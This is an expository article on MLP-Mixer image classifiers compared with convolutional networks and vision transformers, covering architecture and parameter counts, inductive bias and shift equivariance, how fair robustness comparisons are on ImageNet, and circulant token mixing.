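# Robustness, Shift Invariance and Shape Bias of MLP-Mixers Compared with Convolutional Networks and Vision Transformers

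## What does an MLP-Mixer assume about images?

An MLP-Mixer, or Mixer, is a neural network that classifies images with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of layers in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs followed by a simple nonlinear function. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and alternates between an MLP that works across patches and an MLP that works within each patch. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues at Google Research proposed the design in *MLP-Mixer* (2021), when the leading image classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). CNNs apply the same small filters at every position of an image. ViTs also start from patches but relate them by self-attention, which computes for each image how strongly each patch draws on every other. Mixer uses neither self-attention nor sliding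 filters, yet with enough training data its larger versions came within a percentage point of the accuracy of transformers of the same size.

The designers of CNNs built in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A Mixer has to learn most of this from examples. If it ends up about as accurate, it may have learned the same things, or it may distinguish classes in other ways and misclassify different images. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy on ordinary test images, so they have also compared CNNs, Mixers and vision transformers on shifted, shuffled, corrupted and adversarially altered images, and have examined the models' errors and internal representations.

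Image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). A classifier gives every class a score, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unmodified images.

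### One image through Mixer-B/16

Mixer-B/16, the base-sized model with 16-pixel patches, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A 14 by 14 grid divides the image into 196 non-overlapping patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One linear layer, the patch embedding, maps each patch to a vector of 768 channels, called a token, using the same weights for all patches. The tokens form a table X with S = 196 rows, one per patch, and C = 768 columns, one per channel. The table keeps this shape through the model's twelve blocks.

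Each block has two steps. Token mixing works down the columns: it takes the 196 values of one channel, one from each patch, and passes them through a perceptron with 384 hidden units that returns 196 new values. All 768 channels use the same perceptron. Channel mixing works along the rows: it takes the 768 values of one token and passes them through a perceptron with 3,072 hidden units, which all 196 tokens share. Tolstikhin and colleagues write the block as

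$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \quad i = 1,\dots,C$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \quad j = 1,\dots,S$$

Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and LayerNorm rescales the channels of each token to a common mean and spread. The terms X and U that stand alone on the right are skip connections, which add the input of a step to its output, so the perceptron only computes a correction to that input. After the twelfth block and one more normalisation, the network averages the 196 tokens into one vector of 768 numbers, and a linear classifier turns that vector into 1,000 class scores.

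The published sizes fix the number of parameters in a block:

| Part of one block | Weights | Biases, scales and offsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mixing | 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 | 384 + 196 = 580 | 151,108 |
| Channel mixing | 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 | 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 | 4,722,432 |
| Two LayerNorms | none | 2 × 2 × 768 = 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Whole block | 4,869,120 | 7,492 | 4,876,612 |

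The twelve blocks, the patch embedding (590,592 parameters) and the last normalisation (1,536) have 59.1 million parameters in total, which agrees with the 59 million that Tolstikhin and colleagues report without the classifier. Token mixing accounts for 3% of a block's parameters, but it is the only step that passes information between parts of the image before the final average.

The token-mixing perceptron is small because all channels share it. A separate perceptron for each channel would need about 116 million parameters per block. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried using separate perceptrons and saw no noticeable improvement, so sharing seems to harm performance little.

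### The same image through a ResNet and a vision transformer

ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN from He and colleagues, starts with filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move across the image two pixels at a time. They produce a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 channels, which a pooling step reduces to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages. Each block reduces the number of channels, applies 3 by 3 filters, expands the channels again and adds a skip connection. The grid shrinks from 56 positions a side in the first stage to 28, 14 and then 7, while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages the 49 remaining positions and classifies the result. Every step before that average is local, so the network can combine information from distant parts of the image only after many layers have widened the region that feeds into each value. The Mixer doesn't shrink its grid in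 stages, and any patch can affect any other in the first block.

The transformer's route is much closer to the Mixer's. ViT-B/16, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the same 196 patches and projects each one to 768 channels. It puts an extra "class" token in front of them, whose final state feeds the classifier, and adds to every token a learned vector, the position embedding, that marks its place. In each of twelve layers, learned linear maps turn every token into a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weights are

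$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\big)$$

and the output is Av, so each token receives an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys. Twelve such "heads" run side by side, each with D_h = 64 dimensions. A perceptron of 768, 3,072 and 768 units then processes each token separately, just as channel mixing does in the Mixer.

ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 therefore have the same patches, depth, width and channel perceptron, and they differ mainly in how tokens exchange information. Attention uses about 2.36 million weights per layer for this, while token mixing uses about 0.15 million. This accounts for nearly all of the gap between ViT-B/16's 86 million parameters and Mixer-B/16's 59 million. If the two models behave differently after the same training, the mixing step is the likely cause. A difference between either of them and ResNet-50 could have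 several causes.

### Inductive bias, equivariance and invariance

Many different functions fit the same training images, and a network's inductive bias, or prior, determines which of them it learns. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define inductive bias as whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a stricter definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Here, an algorithm's bias is a minimal set of assumptions B from which, together with the training data D and a new input x, the algorithm's prediction for x can be deduced. Besides architecture, Battaglia and colleagues list weight decay, data augmentation and the optimiser as sources of inductive bias, so differences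 in training recipe matter when comparing networks.

A strong prior reduces the data a model needs, but it hurts performance if it is wrong. Convolution builds in two priors that suit photographs. Battaglia and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels vary together far more than distant ones, which favours local filters, and that image statistics are much the same across an image, which favours using the same filters at every position.

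Reuse across positions has an exact consequence. Write T for a transformation of the input, such as a shift by t pixels, and Φ for a layer or a whole network. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call Φ equivariant if

$$\Phi(T x) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

where T′ is a corresponding transformation of the output. If the object moves, its features move with it. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing, so that the output stays the same. For a filter ψ sliding over an image f, equivariance to shifts follows in one line, by renaming the summation variable:

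$$\sum_y f(y-t)\,\psi(y-x) = \sum_y f(y)\,\psi\big(y-(x-t)\big)$$

The left side is the filter's response at x in the shifted image, and the right side is its response at x − t in the original image. Global average pooling then discards the positions, so the equivariant features produce an invariant output.

Real CNNs are only approximately shift-equivariant. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) notes that finite images and their borders break exact equivariance. *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (2021) points out that with downsampling, the output map shifts by a scaled-down amount. A one-pixel shift of the input therefore doesn't correspond to a whole-pixel shift on a 7 by 7 grid.

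### Which assumptions the Mixer drops and which it keeps

Han, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Connection between Local Attention and Dynamic Depth-wise Convolution*, put the spatial steps of all three families into one form, which makes the differences easy to see. Take a single channel, list its values at N positions, and treat the spatial step as multiplication by an N × N matrix. For a row of four positions, a filter of width three and a freely learned layer give

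$$M_{\text{conv}} = \begin{pmatrix} a_2 & a_3 & 0 & 0\\ a_1 & a_2 & a_3 & 0\\ 0 & a_1 & a_2 & a_3\\ 0 & 0 & a_1 & a_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{free}} = \begin{pmatrix} m_{11} & m_{12} & m_{13} & m_{14}\\ m_{21} & m_{22} & m_{23} & m_{24}\\ m_{31} & m_{32} & m_{33} & m_{34}\\ m_{41} & m_{42} & m_{43} & m_{44} \end{pmatrix}$$

The convolution matrix has three numbers to learn. Its zeros make it local, and its repeated diagonals apply the same weights at every position. The token-mixing matrix is full, with sixteen separately learned numbers in this example. A real Mixer uses two such matrices with a GELU between them. A ViT's matrix is also full, but the network computes its entries from the image using the attention formula.

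The table compares these properties, with a plain perceptron applied to all pixels as the limiting case. It draws on Han and colleagues and on *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, a survey of MLP architectures by Liu, Li and colleagues (2021).

| | CNN (ResNet) | ViT | MLP-Mixer | Plain perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one spatial step | A small window | Whole image | Whole image | Whole image |
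| Sharing across positions | Same filter everywhere | Same query, key and value maps everywhere; the resulting weights differ for each pair of tokens | None in token mixing; full in patch embedding and channel mixing | None |
| Mixing weights depend on the input | No | Yes | No | No |
| Source of position information | Layout of the filter; image borders | Position embeddings | A separate weight for each patch position | A separate weight for each pixel |

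Han and colleagues treat attention weights as shared across the channels of a head, while the survey describes self-attention as channel-specific. In both sources, token mixing applies the same weights to every channel.

A Mixer needs no position embeddings because the order of the patches is built into its weights (last row of the table). The first column of W₁ always multiplies patch 1, and the last always multiplies patch 196. A ViT without position embeddings treats its input as an unordered collection of patches. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 without them, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test that fits a linear classifier on five ImageNet images per class. The Mixer's arrangement is simpler but less flexible, because its token-mixing matrices fit only one number of patches and have to grow if the image does.

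The patch embedding and the channel perceptron treat all patches alike, so if the patches change places, their outputs change places in the same way. Tolstikhin and colleagues call this "positional invariance", though in the terms above it is equivariance. The final average ignores order. The prior is missing from token mixing, where a patch that moves one place along is multiplied by different weights. Token mixing would be equivariant to such moves if its matrices had a suitable repeating (circulant) pattern, but nothing in the architecture imposes one.

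Tolstikhin and colleagues note that the Mixer can be seen as "a very special CNN", with 1 by 1 convolutions for channel mixing and filters as large as the whole image for token mixing. This is correct but somewhat misleading about priors, because a filter as large as the image cannot slide across it and so provides neither locality nor reuse of weights across positions.

The Mixer also makes assumptions about images. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) studied a network without them, a perceptron that receives all pixels as one long list. It has no patches and no shared weights, so reordering the pixels of every image in the same way would make no difference to it. A single layer of this kind that mapped a 224 by 224 colour image to an output of equal size would need about 22.7 billion weights. The paper used images of 64 by 64 pixels instead. Its best perceptron trained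 on ImageNet alone reached 31.7% accuracy after 5,000 epochs with heavy data augmentation, while a small ResNet reached 69.7%. Mixer-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone, reaches 76.4%.

The two perceptron-based results are not strictly comparable, because the plain perceptron used smaller images and a different training recipe. But resolution alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap, and Bachmann and colleagues stress that patches and shared parameters add a great deal of inductive bias. The Mixer is therefore far from assumption-free, though it lacks a prior about how patches relate to one another in space.

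*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares a Mixer with a standard transformer on two synthetic sequence tasks rather than images. The Mixer learned about ten times faster on a task that involves learning a linear map, but did worse than the transformer on a cellular automaton, in which each cell depends on its neighbours. The paper suggests this is because the Mixer must learn the same local window separately at every position. Weak priors therefore change which patterns are easy to learn, rather than making all learning harder.

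### A different solution or a less accurate one?

Comparisons often use ResMLP or gMLP in place of the Mixer. ResMLP (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, *ResMLP*, 2021) replaces the token-mixing perceptron with a single linear layer across patches, and replaces LayerNorm with a learned rescaling and offset of each channel. gMLP (Liu, Dai and colleagues, *Pay Attention to MLPs*, 2021) also has a single linear layer across patches, but applies it to half of the channels and multiplies the result element by element with the other half.

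The accuracy figures are consistent with priors substituting for data. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% and ViT-B/16 79.7%. Both arrived at very similar training losses, so the Mixer fitted its training images about as well but generalised less well from them. With pre-training on JFT-300M, Google's private set of 300 million labelled images, the largest Mixer reached 86.3% and the corresponding ViT 86.7%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when comparing ViTs with ResNets. The ResNets did better with little data, and the ViTs overtook them with more. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Mixer and ResMLP beat standard transformers on larger datasets, but the original JFT-300M results do not support this for the Mixer.

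If data can replace a prior, networks might also learn the structure that the prior would have imposed, and some learned weights look that way. In the early layers of ResMLP, Touvron and colleagues found cross-patch weights that resemble shifted copies of one local filter. The trained gMLP also has spatial weights that are local and nearly the same from position to position, although neither architecture requires this. The Mixer's weights show this pattern less clearly. Tolstikhin and colleagues saw some units in the early blocks that respond to small regions and others that span the whole image, but no clear structure deeper in the network.

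Evidence also suggests that a prior can have effects that extra data does not remove. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a modern CNN with built-in equivariance to quarter-turn rotations. The constraint improved accuracy substantially when training data were scarce, but it gave structure to the internal representation at every data size. This result may not carry over from rotations in a CNN to shifts in a Mixer, but it does show that equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same solution.

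In 2021, Tolstikhin and colleagues suggested that others study which differences, "if any", separate the Mixer's features from those of CNNs and transformers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) still includes Mixers among the networks it examines. An open question is whether weaker priors lead a network to a different solution or only to a less accurate version of the same one.

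## When is a comparison between architectures fair?

A trained Mixer and a trained ResNet may behave differently because of their architectures, but also because they learned from different images, with different augmentation and optimisers, or because one is more accurate than the other. Researchers have handled this in four ways. Some compare public checkpoints, the trained weights that others have released. Some train every model themselves with one recipe. Some select models that are equally accurate. Others collect hundreds of models and compare the families after adjusting for clean accuracy.

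Even clean accuracy depends on which trained versions of the models are compared. In 2021, three groups measured it for public versions of Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16: Benz, Ham and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*; Shao, Shi and colleagues in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*; and Morrison, Gilby and colleagues in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*. RobustART, a robustness benchmark from the same year, trained its own versions.

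| Clean accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Mixer-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | 76.5 | 81.4 | 4.9 |
| Shao and colleagues | 73.8 | 75.7 | 1.9 |
| Morrison and colleagues | 72.5 | 75.7 | 3.2 |
| RobustART | 62.6 | 66.7 | 4.1 |

The Mixer's accuracy varies by 14 points and the transformer's by 15, although each architecture is nominally the same in every row. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between families that the studies were meant to explain.

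### Comparing public checkpoints

Comparing public checkpoints takes little compute and is the right design for someone choosing among available models, but it is much weaker evidence about architecture. Benz and colleagues concede that, with public models, ruling out all other influences is nearly impossible. In their results, for example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 76.1% accuracy, while the same architecture reached 81.2% after pre-training on roughly a billion images with hashtags.

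Pre-training data also explains much of the 4.9-point gap in the table's first row. The main ViT-B/16 in Benz and colleagues' comparison was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. Their Mixers were trained only on standard ImageNet. Benz and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained only on standard ImageNet, which reached 76.7%, just 0.2 points above the Mixer.

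Models with the same architecture and pre-training set can still differ in accuracy. Tolstikhin and colleagues list 84.6% for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with extra regularisation, three points above the one that Benz and colleagues tested. According to a reply in *Potential discrepancy between the weights between Huggingface and Timm for google/vit-base-patch16-224-in21k*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, timm, a popular library of trained image models, appears to have moved an old ViT name to newer, better-trained weights. Two groups that load "ViT-B/16" from timm may therefore get different networks.

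The pre-training data listed for a model can also be wrong. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* lists ImageNet-21k as the pre-training data for that Mixer-L/16. This is probably a mistake, because the public weights score about 72%, and Tolstikhin and colleagues obtained 82.9% with ImageNet-21k pre-training and 71.8% without it. The documentation of MMClassification, another model library, lists Mixer weights converted from timm as trained from scratch, with 72.3% for the large model.

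However, pre-training can't explain the low scores in the second and third rows. Shao and colleagues also name ImageNet-21k as the pre-training set of their ViT-B/16, yet it scored 75.7%, below Benz and colleagues' transformer that was not trained on the larger set. The Mixers that Morrison and colleagues tested appear to be the ImageNet-only versions. Their large Mixer scored 68.3%, below the base Mixer's 72.5%, and Tolstikhin and colleagues found the large model worse than the base one at this patch size only when they trained on ImageNet alone.

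Benz and colleagues' and Morrison and colleagues' scores for ResNet-50 differ by only 0.1 points. In *Unable to reproduce accuracies on ImageNet validation set*, a PyTorch user reports the same small shortfall from the published figure. On the two ViTs and two Mixers that both groups tested, Morrison and colleagues' scores are 3.5 to 5.7 points lower. Shao and colleagues' scores for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 agree with these lower values to within 0.1 points. Something seems to have lowered the scores of the patch-based models but not those of the CNNs.

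Input normalisation is a plausible candidate. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a mean m from each pixel value p, which lies between 0 and 1, and divides by a standard deviation s. The configuration file for Mixer-B/16 on Hugging Face sets both to 0.5, and so does Hugging Face's file for Mixer-L/16. Most other models use the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's own pixels, as timm's author explains in the GitHub discussion *Change default normalization*, adding that the choice matters little as long as users apply it consistently. Suppose that an evaluator applies the usual ImageNet values to a Mixer. For the red channel, where these are about 0.485 and 0.229, the network receives z′ in place of the z that it expects:

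$$z=\frac{p-0.5}{0.5},\qquad z'=\frac{p-0.485}{0.229}\approx 2.18\,z+0.07$$

The network receives the image at more than twice its normal contrast. A CNN trained with the ImageNet values would be unaffected, which fits the pattern in the scores.

This explanation is a conjecture that assumes the ViT checkpoints required the same 0.5 values as the Mixers and that both teams used the wrong values. It also does not explain why Shao and colleagues' Mixer-B/16 scored 1.3 points higher than Morrison and colleagues' when their transformer scores agreed. If it is right, though, both teams tested ViTs and Mixers on inputs unlike those used in training, which put them at a disadvantage against most of the CNNs.

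### Training every model with one recipe

RobustART avoids uncertainty about where checkpoints came from because its developers trained every model on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with standard augmentation. The benchmark covers 49 architectures, including CNNs, vision transformers and Mixers, and tests them on adversarial perturbations, natural corruptions and "system noise", such as differences in how software decodes and resizes an image.

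The models share a training recipe, with the optimiser as the main exception. Most CNNs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same step size to all weights, while transformers and Mixers used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The benchmark ranks the three families by comparing models of similar size.

This design trains all models on the same images for the same number of epochs, so that none can do better because its designers had a larger dataset or spent longer tuning the augmentation. The remaining differences should come from the architecture, including how it interacts with the training recipe.

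Shao and colleagues object that a single training setting can be good for some architectures and poor for others, so a comparison that looks neutral may favour one family. They were answering Bai and colleagues, who had trained transformers and CNNs with the same settings, but the objection applies equally to RobustART. Shao and colleagues preferred to compare public models, each tuned by its own designers.

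RobustART's clean accuracies suggest that its training recipe did not suit its Mixer or its vision transformer. Its Mixer-B/16 is 13.8 points below the version that Tolstikhin and colleagues trained on the same dataset for 300 epochs, and its ViT-B/16 is 13.0 points below the 300-epoch ViT-B/16 that they list for comparison. Training length explains at most part of these gaps. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov, 2022) trained a plain vision transformer past 76% in 90 epochs and to 80% in 300. The longer run gained about four points, but the 90-epoch run, which was shorter than RobustART's, was already about nine points better than RobustART's ViT-B/16.

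The comparison isn't exact, because *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* concentrates on the smaller ViT-S/16. Its recipe also includes RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions to each training image, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Tolstikhin and colleagues also used both and found that Mixers overfit on datasets of this size without extra regularisation. RobustART's lighter augmentation is therefore a likely cause of its low scores, but this is an inference from separate training runs, since none of these studies changed augmentation and training length one at a time.

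A ResNet-50 depends less on these augmentations. Beyer and colleagues describe 76% as similar to the classic ResNet-50 baseline, which dates from before they were common. RobustART's recipe of 100 epochs with standard augmentation is close to the conditions under which ResNets were developed, so it probably favours CNNs. This may partly explain why RobustART ranks CNNs first on corrupted images. The comparison between ViT and Mixer is safer because both lose about the same amount of accuracy under this recipe. The gap between them is 4.1 points in RobustART and 3.2 in the figures listed by Tolstikhin and colleagues.

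Tuning each architecture separately gives each a fairer chance to do well, but a difference in robustness can then come from training one with heavier augmentation than the other. Training each architecture under several recipes and checking whether the ranking stays the same would be more convincing.

### Selecting models of equal clean accuracy

To find out whether a Mixer has learned something different or has only learned less well, it makes sense to compare equally accurate networks. The closest match comes from Benz and colleagues, who tested ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50. All three were trained only on ImageNet and take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

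| | ViT-B/16 (ImageNet only) | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 76.7 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| Accuracy on the images used for attacks (%) | 85.6 | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 | 60 | 26 |

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer* (2022) argues that researchers often credit attention for transformers' good results before anyone has made a fair comparison. The Mixer can serve as a control because it shares the transformer's patches and channel perceptrons but has no attention. If Mixer and ViT differ from ResNet-50 in the same way, attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation of that difference.

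The models still differ in size and training. The transformer has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 for 300 epochs with the Adam optimiser, RandAugment, mixup and stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. The standard ResNet-50 weights come from an older recipe with SGD and lighter augmentation. The transformer's recipe probably differs from the Mixer's too, since the transformer's 76.7% accuracy is three points below what Tolstikhin and colleagues report for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone.

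If one architecture learns more from the same images, researchers can match the networks' training or their accuracy, but usually not both. Tolstikhin and colleagues compare their Mixer-B/16 with a ViT-B/16 whose accuracy they obtained from the vision transformer's designers. Both networks trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with extra regularisation, but their accuracies differ by 3.2 points. Benz and colleagues compare two networks that have nearly equal accuracy but were probably not trained equally.

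Accuracy also varies between training runs, so PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* recommends three to five runs to judge a change of recipe. The trio has only one trained network per architecture. The 0.6-point spread in clean accuracy is therefore negligible, and a small difference in robustness could also be due to chance.

The networks' accuracies also differ on the images used for most of the attacks, which come from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. ResNet-50 classifies 93.0% of these images correctly, about seven points more than the transformer and the Mixer. Benz and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the final label is wrong, even if the network already misclassified the original image. The attack success rate before any perturbation is therefore 14.4% for the transformer, 13.8% for the Mixer and 7.0% for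 ResNet-50.

Readers can correct for this approximately. Let A be the reported success rate and e the share of images misclassified from the start. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the share of initially correct images that it spoils is

$$\frac{A-e}{1-e}$$

A reported rate of 50% would then mean that the attack changed 42% of the transformer's correct answers to wrong ones, and 46% of ResNet-50's. The correction matters most for weak attacks, where initial errors make up much of the total.

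Benz and colleagues include the ImageNet-only transformer in their main white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. For corruptions, attacks without access to the weights, and perturbations that work across many images, the only ViTs they report results for are the pre-trained ones. In those experiments Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 are still a matched pair, but comparing either with ViT-B/16 again mixes the effects of architecture and pre-training.

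### Conditioning on accuracy across hundreds of models

Three networks are too few to estimate how robustness normally changes with accuracy. With many models, a regression can do this and compare the families at the same time. If model i has clean accuracy aᵢ and scores rᵢ on some other test, a simple version is

$$r_i=\alpha+\beta a_i+\gamma_{f(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

The slope β is how much the score tends to rise with clean accuracy, and γ is how far the models of family f lie above or below the common line. The last term is the variation specific to one model. Effective robustness applies the same idea to data from a shifted distribution. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy on that data exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. A study of 410 models makes this kind of analysis possible for small shifts of the image.

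This design doesn't need a Mixer, a transformer and a CNN with the same accuracy, and averaging over many models reduces the influence of any single training run. But γ also includes the effects of other differences between the families. For example, if most transformers in the collection had extra pre-training data and most CNNs did not, the transformers' γ will include the effect of that data. Adding pre-training to the regression helps only if pre-training varies within the families. The equation also assumes that the score rises equally fast with accuracy in every family, which may be false.

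Mixers are the hardest family to place on such a line because there are so few. Morrison and colleagues tested 14 transformers but only two Mixers, which had the same designers and almost the same training recipe. A larger collection with the same imbalance would give a precise estimate for transformers, but its estimate for Mixers would mostly reflect a handful of checkpoints from 2021.

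## What does a small shift of the image do inside an MLP-Mixer?

Training recipes complicate every measured comparison between MLP-Mixers, convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, but part of a Mixer's response to a shifted image follows from its architecture alone. That part depends on whether the image moves by a whole number of patches.

If a photograph moves 16 pixels to the right, the content of each patch moves unchanged into the next patch. The patch embedding therefore produces the same tokens as before, but one position later, and token mixing applies different weights to them there. If the photograph moves by a single pixel, each patch loses a column of pixels on its right edge and gains one from its neighbour on the left, and every pixel that stays in the patch is multiplied by a different embedding weight. In general, all 196 tokens change before any mixing happens.

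### Whole patches and remainders

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, prove that any cyclic shift splits into these two effects. In a cyclic shift, whatever leaves the image at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge, which keeps the algebra exact. For patches 16 pixels wide, write a shift of s pixels as

$$s = 16q + r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 15$$

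The quotient q is the number of places the tokens move along the grid. The remainder r determines which pixels share a patch, and therefore which tokens the network receives. For example, a shift of 35 pixels is two 16-pixel patches plus 3 pixels, so it moves the tokens two places and also changes them as a shift of 3 pixels would. The remainder can take 16 values in each direction, so one image has 256 different token tables, not counting cyclic rearrangements.

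A small shift changes a token much less when the embedding's filters respond to coarse features than when they respond to fine ones. As Liu and colleagues note in their survey, the patch embedding is a convolution whose filter size and stride (the distance between neighbouring filter positions) both equal the patch size. With a stride of one pixel, it would be equivariant to every cyclic shift. With a stride of 16, it keeps only one in 256 of those responses, and a one-pixel shift changes which ones it keeps. For example, if a row of 16 pixels alternates between +1 and −1, a filter with the same pattern gives a response of 16 before a one-pixel shift and −16 after it. A filter that averages the pixels gives 0 both times.

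### When is token mixing equivariant?

When an image shifts by a whole number of patches, the patch embedding, LayerNorm, channel mixing and skip connections preserve shift equivariance because they treat every token alike. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, likewise find that the normalisation and per-token perceptrons of a vision transformer preserve equivariance. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, count LayerNorm among the parts that break equivariance, but they also require equivariance to shifts by a fraction of a position.

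That leaves token mixing. Take one channel, list its values at N positions in a row, and let a single linear layer with matrix W mix them. Let S move every value one place along and return the last value to the front, so that (Sx)ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁. The layer is equivariant if shifting and then mixing gives the same result as mixing and then shifting. Since this must hold for every input x,

$$WS = SW$$

Now compare the entries in row i and column j, counting positions modulo N. Multiplying by S on the right moves the columns of W, and multiplying on the left moves its rows:

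$$(WS)_{ij} = W_{i,\,j+1}, \qquad (SW)_{ij} = W_{i-1,\,j}$$

Setting these equal means that a step one row down and one column to the right never changes the entry. Each entry then depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers:

$$W_{ij} = w_{(i-j)\bmod N}$$

An N×N matrix commutes with the cyclic shift if and only if it is circulant, a lemma in Bamieh's *Discovering Transforms* (2018). A circulant matrix has N free numbers instead of N². A linear layer that is equivariant to cyclic shifts must therefore be a convolution, as *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) points out.

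Four tokens are enough to see the difference. Let C be the circulant matrix with first column (2, 1, 0, 3), and let A be an arbitrary matrix:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2&3&0&1\\ 1&2&3&0\\ 0&1&2&3\\ 3&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0&1\\ 0&1&3&2\\ 2&0&1&1\\ 1&0&2&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Output for x = (1, 2, 0, 0) | Output for Sx = (0, 1, 2, 0) | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (8, 5, 2, 3) | (3, 8, 5, 2) | 4.5 and 4.5 |
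| A | (5, 2, 2, 1) | (2, 7, 2, 4) | 2.5 and 3.75 |

With C, the second output is the first one moved along by one place. With A, it contains new values.

The averages matter because they feed the classifier. If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole stack f, and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show in one line why pooling then gives invariance:

$$\sum_m f(Sx)_m = \sum_m \big(S f(x)\big)_m = \sum_m f(x)_m$$

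The shift only reorders the terms of the sum. The first equality holds only if every layer before the average is equivariant. An ordinary Mixer is therefore not shift-invariant, even though it averages its tokens.

In a real Mixer, the GELU between the two token-mixing matrices acts on each value separately, so it commutes with S. Two square circulant matrices with a GELU between them would therefore also be equivariant, but a single circulant matrix without a hidden layer is the simplest option.

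### The Circulant Channel-Specific mixer

Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone*, built such a layer and named it the Circulant Channel-Specific (CCS) token-mixing MLP. It learns a vector w of N weights and arranges them in a circulant matrix. If ûᵢ is the normalised token at position i, the mixed token is

$$\bar u_i = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w_j\, \hat u_{(i+j)\bmod N}$$

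The weight depends on how many places away the other token is, not on i. In a second change, called "channel-specific", CCS divides the channels into G groups and gives each group its own vector, instead of sharing one set of weights across all channels.

For N = 196 tokens, a free matrix has N² = 38,416 weights and a circulant one has 196. With the paper's default of eight groups, CCS uses GN = 1,568 weights, about 1% of the 150,528 in the two token-mixing matrices of a Mixer-B/16 block. Giving each group its own vector is practical only because each vector is so short.

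Yu and colleagues trained networks with and without CCS on ImageNet alone, for 300 epochs and with the same settings:

| | Ordinary token mixing | CCS with 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 77.2% (59M parameters) | 79.8% (57M) |
| ResMLP-36 | 79.8% (44M) | 80.6% (43M) |

The circulant structure can't be credited with the whole gain in Mixer-B/16, because CCS also removes the hidden layer and its GELU. ResMLP has no hidden layer, and there the paper varies the number of groups. One group, which isolates the circulant structure, gives 80.0%, four give 80.4%, and eight give 80.6%. Using 384 groups, one per channel, gives no further improvement. The circulant structure thus accounts for 0.2 points in ResMLP-36, which could be chance, and the groups for another 0.6. The more telling result is that ResMLP-36 lost no accuracy with 99.5% fewer token-mixing weights, which suggests that separate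 weights for every position are of little use on ImageNet.

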